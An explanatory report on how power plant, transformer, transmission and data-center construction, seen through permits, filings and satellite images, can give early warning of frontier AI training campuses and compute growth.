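# Power plant and grid construction lead times as early warning of frontier AI scaling

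## What must be built before a large AI training campus can run?

A training campus is one or more neighboring data-center buildings with AI chips that a company can use to train a large model. Most campuses also run finished models for users. The largest now use as much electricity as a city, so they need power plants, lines, transformers and cooling machinery, most of which stand outdoors and take months or years to build. Frontier scaling, the growth in the computing power used to develop the most capable AI models, therefore involves visible construction before the chips run.

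Several groups want to read those traces early. Grid operators have to plan for the load. Governments that worry about what the next models can do want time to prepare tests, rules or defenses, and forecasters want to know how much computing power developers will have in two or three years. But public listings of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, which is why several organizations have turned to satellite images, the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In *Information is Power* (2026), the US advocacy group ARI asks Congress to require reporting of data-center electricity use, with training separated from the everyday running of models. For now, much of what outsiders know comes from the research organization Epoch AI, which keeps an open database of AI data centers compiled largely from satellite images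 and permits.

### From the power plant to the chip

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts of electrical power, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. One gigawatt is enough for around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Power figures for campuses nearly always give capacity, the most a site can draw. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

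A large AI training campus needs power plants to generate its electricity. If it draws from the public grid, high-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity from plants that may be far away. Before it can draw that power, the campus needs an interconnection, meaning the studies, contracts and construction work that connect a large consumer or a power plant to the grid. Grid operators and utilities keep a list of waiting requests, called the interconnection queue.

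A campus can instead use behind-the-meter power, which is generated at or beside the campus and reaches it without passing through the public grid. This usually means natural gas turbines. Gas is relatively cheap and available all day, and gas plants can be built fairly quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant of 41 turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its Colossus 2 campus in Memphis. The company received the air permit in March 2026, according to xAI. Many campuses use both sources, often starting with gas and adding grid power later.

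The next requirement is a substation, which lowers the transmission voltage to a level the campus can use. In US satellite images, it looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. Nearly every campus eventually has one, because even those that start behind the meter almost always join the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Rows of diesel generators beside the buildings provide backup power.

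Inside, the electricity goes to racks of servers. A standard Nvidia rack, the NVL72, is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip). Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which air alone removes poorly at such densities. Most new AI buildings therefore pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it outside to chillers or evaporative cooling towers, large machines with fans on top. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is an exception because it cools its buildings directly with air and has no chillers or cooling towers outside.

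A campus can run only as many chips as its most limited system can support. A finished building can't run any until a substation or turbines can supply it with power. Because some electrical equipment and most new transmission lines take years to obtain, power often determines when a campus can start running.

### What a megawatt figure measures

Two honest figures for the same campus can differ by 40 percent. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling and other overheads. The ratio between them is the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness:

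facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The PUE that companies publish covers energy use over a period, often a year, and tends to be lower than the peak because cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Google's published PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025.

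Some of the IT power also goes to equipment other than GPUs. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs use, that switches and management machines multiply this by 1.14, and that the facility multiplies it again by 1.4. The campus therefore needs 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs use, so about 41 MW of every 100 MW it can draw reaches them.

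Each of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 103 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's best estimate of facility power is 147 MW per building. These figures put the campus at about 824 MW of IT power and almost 1.2 GW of facility power. A claim that a site is "the first gigawatt data center" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which measure it uses.

A campus's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power. Analysts measure this capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit precision, or roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second at peak. New Carlisle has 26 percent more IT power than Abilene but about 20 percent less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

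### Why the sites are so large

Training a large model keeps many thousands of chips working on the same calculation, and they must constantly exchange results, which is easier over short distances. Spreading the work over several campuses adds network links that can fail mid-run and requires approval in several places instead of one. Google is the main exception to single-site training. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* quotes analysts at SemiAnalysis, who call the company a "master" of training across data centers. In the explainer for its 2025 database, Epoch AI guessed that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years, but was far from certain. If developers do spread their runs out, the size of any one campus will no longer limit the size of a training run, and observers will have to add up the capacity of several sites.

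*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and kept pace with the largest training runs, which grew by a factor of four to five a year. Growth has since sped up. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The ratio between these annual rates is 1.4, which fits the yearly gain of roughly 40 percent in hardware efficiency given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Better chips account for part of the growth in computing, and the rest requires new power supply.

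The three campuses at the top of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in its edition of November 6, were these:

| Campus | Chip owner | AI users | IT power | Projected IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | 1,112,000 |
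| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW (reached) | 1,019,000 |

By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and moved it to first place. The largest campus under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

These are all outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain. The list is also incomplete, since Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent.

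### Five dates in the life of a campus

A data center has at least five important dates, which can be years apart: the announcement, the start of construction, first power, full power, and the release of a model trained there. News reports often give just one date, when the data center "opens."

Of these, an announcement is the weakest evidence. Some developers ask utilities for electricity without firm plans to build anything, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes how these "phantom" data centers make the buildout harder to track. Companies also announce capacity they do not yet have. According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian trade report, Colossus 2 started up in January 2026 and Elon Musk spoke of launching 1 GW, but satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW.

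Sources also disagree about when construction starts. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 2024, while DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September of that year. Measuring from the later date would make Amazon look seven months faster. Some campuses have no clear start date. Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, began in 2017 as a conventional data center, and Meta turned it toward AI only in early 2025.

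First power is the date a campus first runs computing equipment on live electricity. Outsiders rarely see it happen, so without better evidence Epoch AI assumes that a building starts up 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Company statements can also be unclear about the date, because some companies call a site "operational" when it draws power and others when the computing clusters come online. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI judges that the first building was in full operation around September 26, so first power could fall anywhere between those dates.

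A campus reaches full power when everything in the plan is running, but reports often confuse this with the opening of the first phase. DataCenterNews described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025, though the same article listed 30 planned buildings. Epoch AI estimates that only seven were running that month, with 398 MW of IT power, about a fifth of what it now projects for 2028.

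The last step is the release of a model, and construction records alone can't determine the date. The developer still has to train the model, perhaps on only part of the site, then test it and decide to release it. The developer may not be the company that built the campus. For example, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*).

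### When a long lead time gives warning

Lead time is the time from ordering equipment, or applying for a grid connection, to having it in service. Warning time is the time from the first dependable sign of a campus that an outsider can see to the date the campus runs at a stated size. A warning time estimate therefore needs to specify both the sign and the size. By the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing at Abilene came 16 months before the first building was fully running, at 103 MW, and 29 months before the estimated date for all 824 MW. The shorter figure should matter more to a government that needs to act before the first large training run.

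An item with a long lead time gives early warning only if outsiders can observe when the lead time starts and tie it to a particular campus, and if the campus cannot run without the item.

A buyer can keep a turbine order private for as long as it likes, but cleared land shows up even in coarse, free satellite images, which arrive about every three days when clouds allow. At OpenAI's planned campus in New Mexico, images from June 2026 showed graded building pads and two cleared areas that were probably meant for on-site generation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, with completion not expected until 2028. A project with thousands of construction workers and fields of cooling machinery is hard to hide, though the methods for estimating megawatts from such images have their own errors.

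Linking an early sign to a specific campus can be harder. A turbine maker's full order book is evidence of heavy demand, but that demand may not come from AI companies. A request in an interconnection queue may be for a project that will never be built. Different companies' data centers can also be close together. While looking for part of Prometheus in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers it had not known about. Even when a building's owner is known, the AI developer using it may not be, because developers' deals to rent computing power from cloud companies are often secret.

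Fast builders have learned to start running a campus before all its planned grid equipment is ready. When Abilene's first building went live in September 2025, the campus's new 1 GW substation was unfinished, but an older 200 MW substation could power the first two buildings. A forecast based on the new substation would have put first power too late, though the later stages still needed it because the old one could not carry the whole campus. Colossus 2 went further and started on gas turbines and batteries, with 1.2 GW from the grid to follow. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, the company behind Colossus 2 now begins building well before it has decided how to power a site. If so, the years a utility needs for a grid connection are of very little use in predicting when the chips will start.

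A campus can't run until the equipment it needs is installed, but it may start later than that. In June 2026, the first building at CoreWeave's Helios campus in Texas had its roof, generators and cooling in place. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* still put the building's running IT power at zero, because work continued in the yard and CoreWeave probably had chips left to install.

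## How long do power plants, substations and transmission lines take?

Abilene's first building was fully running 16 months after crews began clearing the land. Most of the equipment that brings electricity to a campus takes longer. A large gas turbine ordered at the end of 2026 will probably not run until 2030 or 2031, a large transformer takes two to four years to arrive, and a new transmission line can take longer than either.

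These lead times include the wait for equipment from the factory, the wait for permits and studies, and construction. Adding these stages together overstates the total because they overlap. For example, a utility can seek permits and pour foundations while it waits for a turbine. Equipment orders often leave no public evidence, though permits and construction usually do.

### Gas turbines

The main machine in a utility gas plant is a heavy-duty gas turbine, which can usually generate hundreds of megawatts. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are the three big makers.

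Published waits for gas turbines range from three years to more than five. Siemens Energy executives spoke in August of waits of three years or more, according to Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, writes in *5 year waits and rising costs* that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery, and that one ordered in early 2026 would on average start running in 2031. Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that a Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company had sold out its production and was filling orders for 2030 and 2031.

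Siemens Energy's own numbers fit the longer waits better. It had 69 GW of turbines on order at the end of June. It expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year, according to the energy training company EUCI. At that pace, the existing orders would take about four and a half years to deliver. Some buyers will get turbines sooner, because the company is adding capacity for medium-sized models and customers can pay a premium for faster delivery.

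Work on the plant continues after the turbine arrives. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam, usually takes two to three years to build, though much of that work can happen before delivery. In the US it also needs an air permit, and the Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution. A plant that will feed the public grid also needs its own interconnection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically spent nearly five years between their interconnection request and commercial operation. Most of those were solar, wind and battery projects, so the figure is only a rough guide to gas plants.

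### What the turbine order books show

GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract in mid-2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of that, 53 GW was firm orders and 63 GW was slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for customers who have not yet placed a firm order.

The total grew from 62 GW in September 2025, according to GE Vernova (2025), to 83 GW at the end of that year. The company reported 122 GW in its October 2026 results and expects at least 130 GW by the end of December, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026).

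| Maker | Firm orders | Orders plus reservations | Delivery dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW (June 2026) | 122 GW (September 2026) | Taking reservations for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW (June 2026) | 90–100 GW (company forecast for September 2026) | Three years or more; 2030–2031 also quoted |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Record backlog, size in GW not given | Not given | 2029–2030 schedule very tight |

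The GE Vernova delivery date comes from Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). The Mitsubishi entry comes from ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), which relays an interview in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Mitsubishi signed contracts for 31 large turbines in the last nine months of 2025, 15 more than in the same months of 2024 (Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, 2026).

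Siemens Energy's November results showed about €68 billion of new orders in the fiscal year (Käckenhoff and Steitz, 2026, *Siemens Energy beglückt Anleger mit mehr Dividende und Aktienrückkauf*) and a total backlog of €164 billion (dpa, 2026, *4,1 Milliarden*). Both figures cover the whole company, including grid equipment and wind turbines, so they don't convert into gigawatts of gas power. The company starts changing its name to Omterra in January 2027, so anyone tracking it will need to watch for the new name.

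Reservations in these totals are not firm orders. Siemens Energy's 69 GW appears to contain only firm orders, because it had about 60 GW of orders at the end of March, then booked another 15 GW and shipped 6 GW by the end of June, which gives 69 GW. That is more than GE Vernova's 53 GW of firm orders.

The distinction also affects how far ahead the factories are booked. GE Vernova planned to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Its firm orders alone would keep the factories full until around the end of 2028. If every reservation became an order, the 122 GW would keep them full until about mid-2031.

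Reservations are some evidence of future purchases, because customers pay for them. Siemens Energy's *Earnings release Q4 FY 2025* (2025) attributes part of a sharp rise in cash flow to customers' advance payments, including reservation fees. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to twelve months on average. GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026. Its combined total of orders and reservations rose by 16 GW that quarter even though it shipped 3 GW, so customers must have signed for about 19 GW of new capacity.

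Turbine order figures are little help to a forecaster looking for a particular campus. The makers publish one worldwide total each quarter, usually without naming customers or sites. A buyer may be a utility, a power plant developer or a technology company, and may reserve a slot before choosing where the turbine will go. GE Vernova has described talks with customers in Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico as well as the US. Even when a maker reports data centers separately, it doesn't name the sites. In 2025, for example, S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy had planned 8 GW of turbines for US data centers in half a year, with 6 GW reserved and 2 GW ordered.

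Utility filings sometimes show which data center a planned power plant will serve, which turbine order books cannot. In October 2024, Entergy asked Louisiana regulators to approve three gas plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, to serve a single Meta data center in Richland Parish. The filing came about four years before the first plants were due to run.

### Transformers, breakers and substations

Large power transformers change the voltage of electricity and can weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build most of them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years. The average was 144 weeks for transformers that connect a power plant to the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported earlier that year that some buyers were waiting up to four years. These figures are more than a year old, so current waits could be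 different.

High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off current when a fault occurs, can take just as long. US buyers have commonly waited two to three years. Suppliers of smaller components also have long order books. Trench Group, which GE Vernova agreed to buy in October 2026, makes insulating parts and measuring equipment for high-voltage grids. Some of its roughly $5 billion in backlog and framework agreements runs into the next decade, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026).

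Manufacturers are slowly adding factory capacity. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer manufacturing by 50 percent by 2030, according to Penrod. Trench's new plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, should start making equipment for 765-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage in use on the US grid, in late 2027.

A substation usually takes one to two years to build once the equipment is available. Substations are among the easier grid works to spot from above, but construction may start years after the transformers are ordered, and the order itself is nearly invisible. A developer with several projects can also buy transformers in advance and decide later which campus gets them.

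### Transmission lines and grid studies

Permits usually delay a transmission line more than equipment does. A long line crosses many owners' land and sometimes several states, and any of them can object to the route. The IEA says new lines in advanced economies usually take four to eight years. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began construction in 2023, with completion planned for 2026.

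A state can build transmission lines faster when it controls the whole process. In 2008, Texas regulators approved a plan for about 3,600 miles of lines to carry wind power to the state's cities. The lines were essentially complete by early 2014, nearly six years later.

A campus's own interconnection starts with studies of whether existing lines and substations can carry the load. The studies may take months, but the wait grows to years if the utility must build new lines or substations. In 2024, Dominion Energy told developers in Virginia that new data centers needing more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years for a connection, Bloomberg reported. Earlier customers had waited three or four years. Seven years is an upper limit for one heavily loaded region.

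A wait like that gives outsiders useful warning only if they know about the application. Utilities generally publish the total demand in their queues but keep customers' names confidential. A line's proposed route becomes public when the utility applies for approval, but if the line serves a cluster of data centers, the route may not identify any one of them.

### Restarted and new reactors

Nuclear plants are the easiest power source to detect in advance, because regulators publish much of the licensing record. Restarting a closed plant can take only a few years, since the reactor, cooling system and grid connection already exist. Constellation announced in September 2024 that it would reopen an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with Microsoft buying the power. It first planned to reopen the reactor in 2028, then moved the date up to 2027. Google and NextEra agreed in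 October 2025 to restart the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and are aiming for early 2029. Very few closed US reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

New reactors take much longer. The owners of Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012. Unit 3 began commercial operation in 2023 and Unit 4 in 2024. Smaller designs may be quicker, though Ontario's first small reactor, at Darlington, received its construction license in 2025 and isn't due to supply power until about 2030.

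Even a deal with a named reactor may be weak evidence about a particular data center campus. Under Microsoft's Three Mile Island contract, the reactor supplies electricity to the regional grid, where it can offset the consumption of data centers in several places. Those data centers can also run before the reactor does.

### Working backward from a start date

Suppose a developer wants a campus with 1 GW of facility power to start drawing from the grid in January 2032. The region has no spare capacity, so the utility needs a new gas plant, a transmission line and a substation. The table below shows when each step would have to begin. It uses the waits above, allows a year to install and test transformers after delivery, and assumes the campus is built at the same pace as Abilene, which took 29 months from land clearing to full power.

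| Step | Time before January 2032 | Latest start | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the transmission line | 4–8 years | January 2024 to January 2028 | The route, once the utility applies for approval |
| Apply for a campus connection | 4–7 years | January 2025 to January 2028 | Usually only a regional total |
| Reserve turbine slots | 5.5–6 years | January to July 2026 | A worldwide quarterly total |
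| Place the firm turbine order | About 5 years | January 2027 | A quarterly total, sometimes an announcement |
| Order transformers and breakers | 3.5–5 years | January 2027 to July 2028 | Almost nothing |
| Apply for the gas plant's air permit | 3–4 years | January 2028 to January 2029 | The plant's site and equipment |
| Clear land for the campus | 29 months | August 2029 | The site itself, in satellite images |
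| Start the substation | 1–2 years | January 2030 to January 2031 | Construction, in satellite images |

On this schedule, the developer and the utility would need to make major commitments now, at the end of 2026. An outsider relying on satellite images wouldn't see the campus until the second half of 2029. The air permit would come somewhat earlier, but it would identify a power plant that might be many miles from the campus. A filing like Entergy's, which linked new plants to a single customer, could give about four years' warning of full power, compared with 29 months from land clearing.

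A power plant or grid project gives early warning if its start is visible, it can be linked to one campus, and the campus can't run without it. Turbine orders usually meet none of these conditions. Total orders are public, but individual orders often aren't, and a campus on the grid can draw on existing plants while a new one is built. Transformers meet the last condition better, since a campus needs some way to lower the voltage, but orders for them are private. A new transmission line is public at the approval stage, but it may serve a whole district, and a campus may be able to start without it on part of its planned power.

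The schedule also applies only when the developer waits for a grid connection. Many developers now start with power from smaller turbines, engines or fuel cells at the site, and some avoid the longest steps by moving to a site that is already connected.

### Reusing a connection that already exists

A retired power station often keeps its substation and high-voltage lines. With some changes, these can supply a data center from the grid or connect new generators built beside one. The Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania closed in 2023, and in 2025 its owners announced that they would build up to 4.5 GW of gas power there for data centers, using the plant's existing links to the grid. They still needed turbines, which GE Vernova was due to start delivering in 2026, but they didn't need to spend years finding a route for a major new line.

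Aluminum smelters are useful for a similar reason. They use electricity around the clock, sometimes hundreds of megawatts, so a closed smelter may leave behind a grid connection large enough for a campus. At Rockdale, Texas, a bitcoin mine took over part of a former Alcoa smelter site. In January 2026, the mine's owner, Riot Platforms, agreed to lease data-center capacity there to the chipmaker AMD. The first stage was 25 MW, but the site already had a 700 MW grid connection. A utility must still check that old equipment is safe and that no other customer has taken the capacity.

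Some grids can also supply new customers for most of the year without new power plants. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours when demand peaks, so part of it sits idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25 percent, with the cuts made when the grid is most strained. The estimate covers generating capacity but not bottlenecks on local lines, which could limit how much new demand can connect right away.

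In the January 2032 example, the project would not need the new line or the gas plant if the site already had an adequate connection with enough generation to supply it. If the old transformers were also usable, the longest remaining step would be the 29 months of campus construction. Forecasters watching for a transmission filing or a turbine order would not see one.

However, the number of suitable sites is limited, and many are already known. Retired power stations, closed smelters and large bitcoin mines all appear in public records. A government could list those with grid connections of several hundred megawatts and check them for changes of ownership, demolition or new equipment. The list wouldn't show who intended to train a model, but it would cover some of the places where a campus could appear with very little warning from grid construction.

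### The ceiling set by factory output

Spare grid connections are limited, so new data centers will eventually need new generating capacity. The output of turbine factories then gives a rough limit on how much gas power the world can add, even if nobody outside the industry knows where the turbines are going.

GE Vernova's planned output of 20 GW of turbines a year and Siemens Energy's 15 to 16 GW total about 35 GW. If all those turbines served data centers, with none held in reserve, they would support 25 to 29 GW of IT power a year at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The real figure must be much lower, because other customers want turbines too. Siemens Energy expects worldwide additions of 110 to 120 GW a year, with 70 to 80 GW of that coming from a base market that doesn't depend on data centers. That leaves around a third for data centers and other demand outside the base market. A third of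 the two companies' output is about 12 GW of turbines a year, enough for 8 to 10 GW of IT power. Mitsubishi and smaller manufacturers would add to that.

Forecasters can estimate this ceiling several years ahead because factories also take time to expand. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine plants by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Mitsubishi plans to double its large-turbine capacity between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030. These plans can change. EUCI reports that Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW would depend on firming up future orders.

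Demand for gas turbines is running well ahead of output. Worldwide orders passed 100 GW in 2025, the second-highest year on record (Luckow 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*). Because the factories may already be full, a rise in orders is weak evidence that more turbines will arrive next year and better evidence of how long the queue will be in 2030.

The ceiling helps check near-term forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects US data-center demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, according to ITHome. Most large turbines ordered in 2026 can't contribute to that increase because the wait is three years or more. The extra 35 GW would have to come from earlier orders, existing plants, other kinds of generation or smaller equipment.

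Turbine supply is much less restrictive for the largest campuses, because a single site needs only a small share of the world's turbines. This holds even though the record for IT power at one site has recently been growing about 2.3 times a year, while GE Vernova's planned output grows by about 11 percent a year between 2026 and 2030. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, or roughly 2.7 GW of facility power. Supplying all of it from new gas plants would take about a ninth of what GE Vernova alone plans to make that year. A turbine shortage could therefore slow the growth of AI computing as a whole while the richest developers continued to build larger campuses.

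## How do outsiders find a campus and estimate its power?

People who track campuses start with news reports, local paperwork and satellite images, rather than turbine order books, which seldom identify a particular site. Epoch AI learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, and of the Goodnight campus in Texas from the data firm Aterio. Once Epoch knows roughly where a site is, it searches satellite images for the buildings. If that fails, it looks for a document with an address.

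A campus tends to leave evidence in this order, though some stages overlap or swap places:

| Evidence | What it establishes | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Who owns the land, at least on paper | Usually within weeks of the sale, in county records |
| Utility and regulator filings | How much power a customer wants | When the utility seeks approval |
| Tax agreement | The location and a promised investment | Around the time local officials vote |
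| Air permit | The number and size of generators or turbines | When the agency posts the application |
| Building permit | The layout and a target completion date | Varies by place, and some never go online |
| Cleared land | Work has begun on a site of a certain extent | Within days, if clouds allow |
| Roofs | The building could run in about five months | Within days, if clouds allow |
| Cooling plant | Roughly how much IT power the building can have | When someone obtains a detailed image |
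| Substation | Roughly how much grid power the site can take | During construction, in detailed images |
| Heat | Some of the equipment is running | When a thermal satellite or drone passes |

### Paper records and hidden names

A deed shows who owns a piece of land, but rarely what the owner plans to build. The owner may also be a shell company, a subsidiary that a technology company sets up under an unfamiliar name for one project. Buying this way helps keep sellers from raising the price and rivals from learning the plan. In 2019, the *Washington Post* reported that Google had used a company called Sharka LLC in Midlothian, Texas, where local officials had signed confidentiality agreements.

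Shell companies also appear in permits. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) lists the Mississippi permit for SpaceXAI's turbines under its holder's name, MZX Tech LLC. Some projects also have code names. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists the Abilene campus as "Project Ludicrous" in public notes.

A company can hide its name behind an alias more easily than it can hide construction, because a shell company still has to apply for permits at a real address. The AI developer that will use the chips can stay unknown for longer. One edition of Epoch AI's database names the chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites but a user for only 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. Two more buildings are going up at a Microsoft campus near Atlanta, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* leaves open whether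 Microsoft is the tenant. A user can also withdraw, which satellite images cannot show. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Utility filings may reveal a project's size before its owner is publicly known. When Entergy applied in October 2024 to build its three gas plants in Louisiana, the application's title mentioned only "a single customer." Meta announced the data center that December. The requested power can also far exceed what the site will soon use. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the first two buildings there will have 737 MW of IT power in February 2027.

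Tax agreements usually become public when a county or city votes on them, although officials may have negotiated in private for months. They often include a promised investment, which is a poor guide to power because it may or may not cover computing equipment. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $12 billion of construction per gigawatt of IT power and another $26 billion for computing equipment. Lockwood cites an early description of Abilene as a 206 MW, $3.4 billion development. Under Epoch AI's model, $3.4 billion would imply 283 MW of IT power if it covered construction alone, or 89 MW if it also covered computing equipment.

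Air permits are more useful because the applications list the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Data centers normally need these permits because their diesel generators pollute. An application may also include blueprints, as it did for Abilene's first two buildings. Backup capacity has often matched a data center's peak demand, but the largest AI campuses increasingly install much less, so a site with few generators may still be large.

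Gas turbines also need air permits. Crusoe, the company building Abilene, applied for a 360 MW gas plant there five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and Texas approved it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Cleanview elsewhere dates an air permit application for on-site power to January 2025, which may be a separate filing. Someone watching satellite images would have spotted the site before either date, because crews began clearing the land in May 2024. An estimate of the campus's power based on the permit would also have been too low, since 360 MW is under a third of its eventual facility power.

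Building records give target dates. Developers in Texas register large projects with the state's Department of Licensing and Regulation, and one filing for Abilene gave December 24, 2025, as the expected completion date for four data halls. Epoch AI uses that date for the start of Building 2 because it is consistent with satellite images. According to another filing, Building 4 would be finished by late March 2026. The building looked complete by then, but Epoch AI thinks it started running in May.

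### What satellite images show

Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free and have pixels ten meters across. That is enough to see cleared ground, the outline of a building and a finished roof, but far too coarse to count fans. To identify data-center equipment, FAS recommends pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers may require pixels smaller than 30 centimeters.

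Commercial satellite images detailed enough to show cooling equipment cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single purchase can cost several thousand dollars. Google Earth offers some for free, but users can't choose the date. The free Sentinel-2 images are therefore best for finding out when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. A purchased image is most useful once the cooling equipment is expected to be in place.

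A large building with a flat white roof could be a data center, a factory or a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for three things together:

- **External cooling.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof. From above, a fan sometimes looks like a dark hole.
- **Backup generators.** These are long boxes in neat rows along the walls, sometimes with exhaust stacks. They have no large fans on top.
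- **A substation.** In the US it usually stands in the open, though in some countries it is often inside a building.

If a building has only trucks and loading bays around it, FAS concludes that it is probably a warehouse.

Builders install much of this equipment after the walls and roof, so the earliest images are the least useful for identifying a building's purpose. A familiar design can help identify a building before the equipment appears. Epoch AI identified Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by comparing them with ones it already knew in Indiana.

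*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more skeptical. It says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, and that even telling a data center from another industrial building may be hard, with cooling as the best clue. The first objection is stronger. An AI rack gives off about ten times as much heat as a conventional rack, so a lot of cooling around a small building suggests AI use, but confirming it generally takes a document or a company statement.

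Software can search much larger areas than an analyst can. *Smartflow* (2025) describes a model that compares images of the same place over time and marks heavy construction, sometimes as early as land clearing. Its developers trained it to flag large industrial and commercial projects and ignore single-family homes, sports fields and roads. Its output would still include warehouses and factories as well as data centers. FAS considers automatic detection of data centers mostly conceptual for now.

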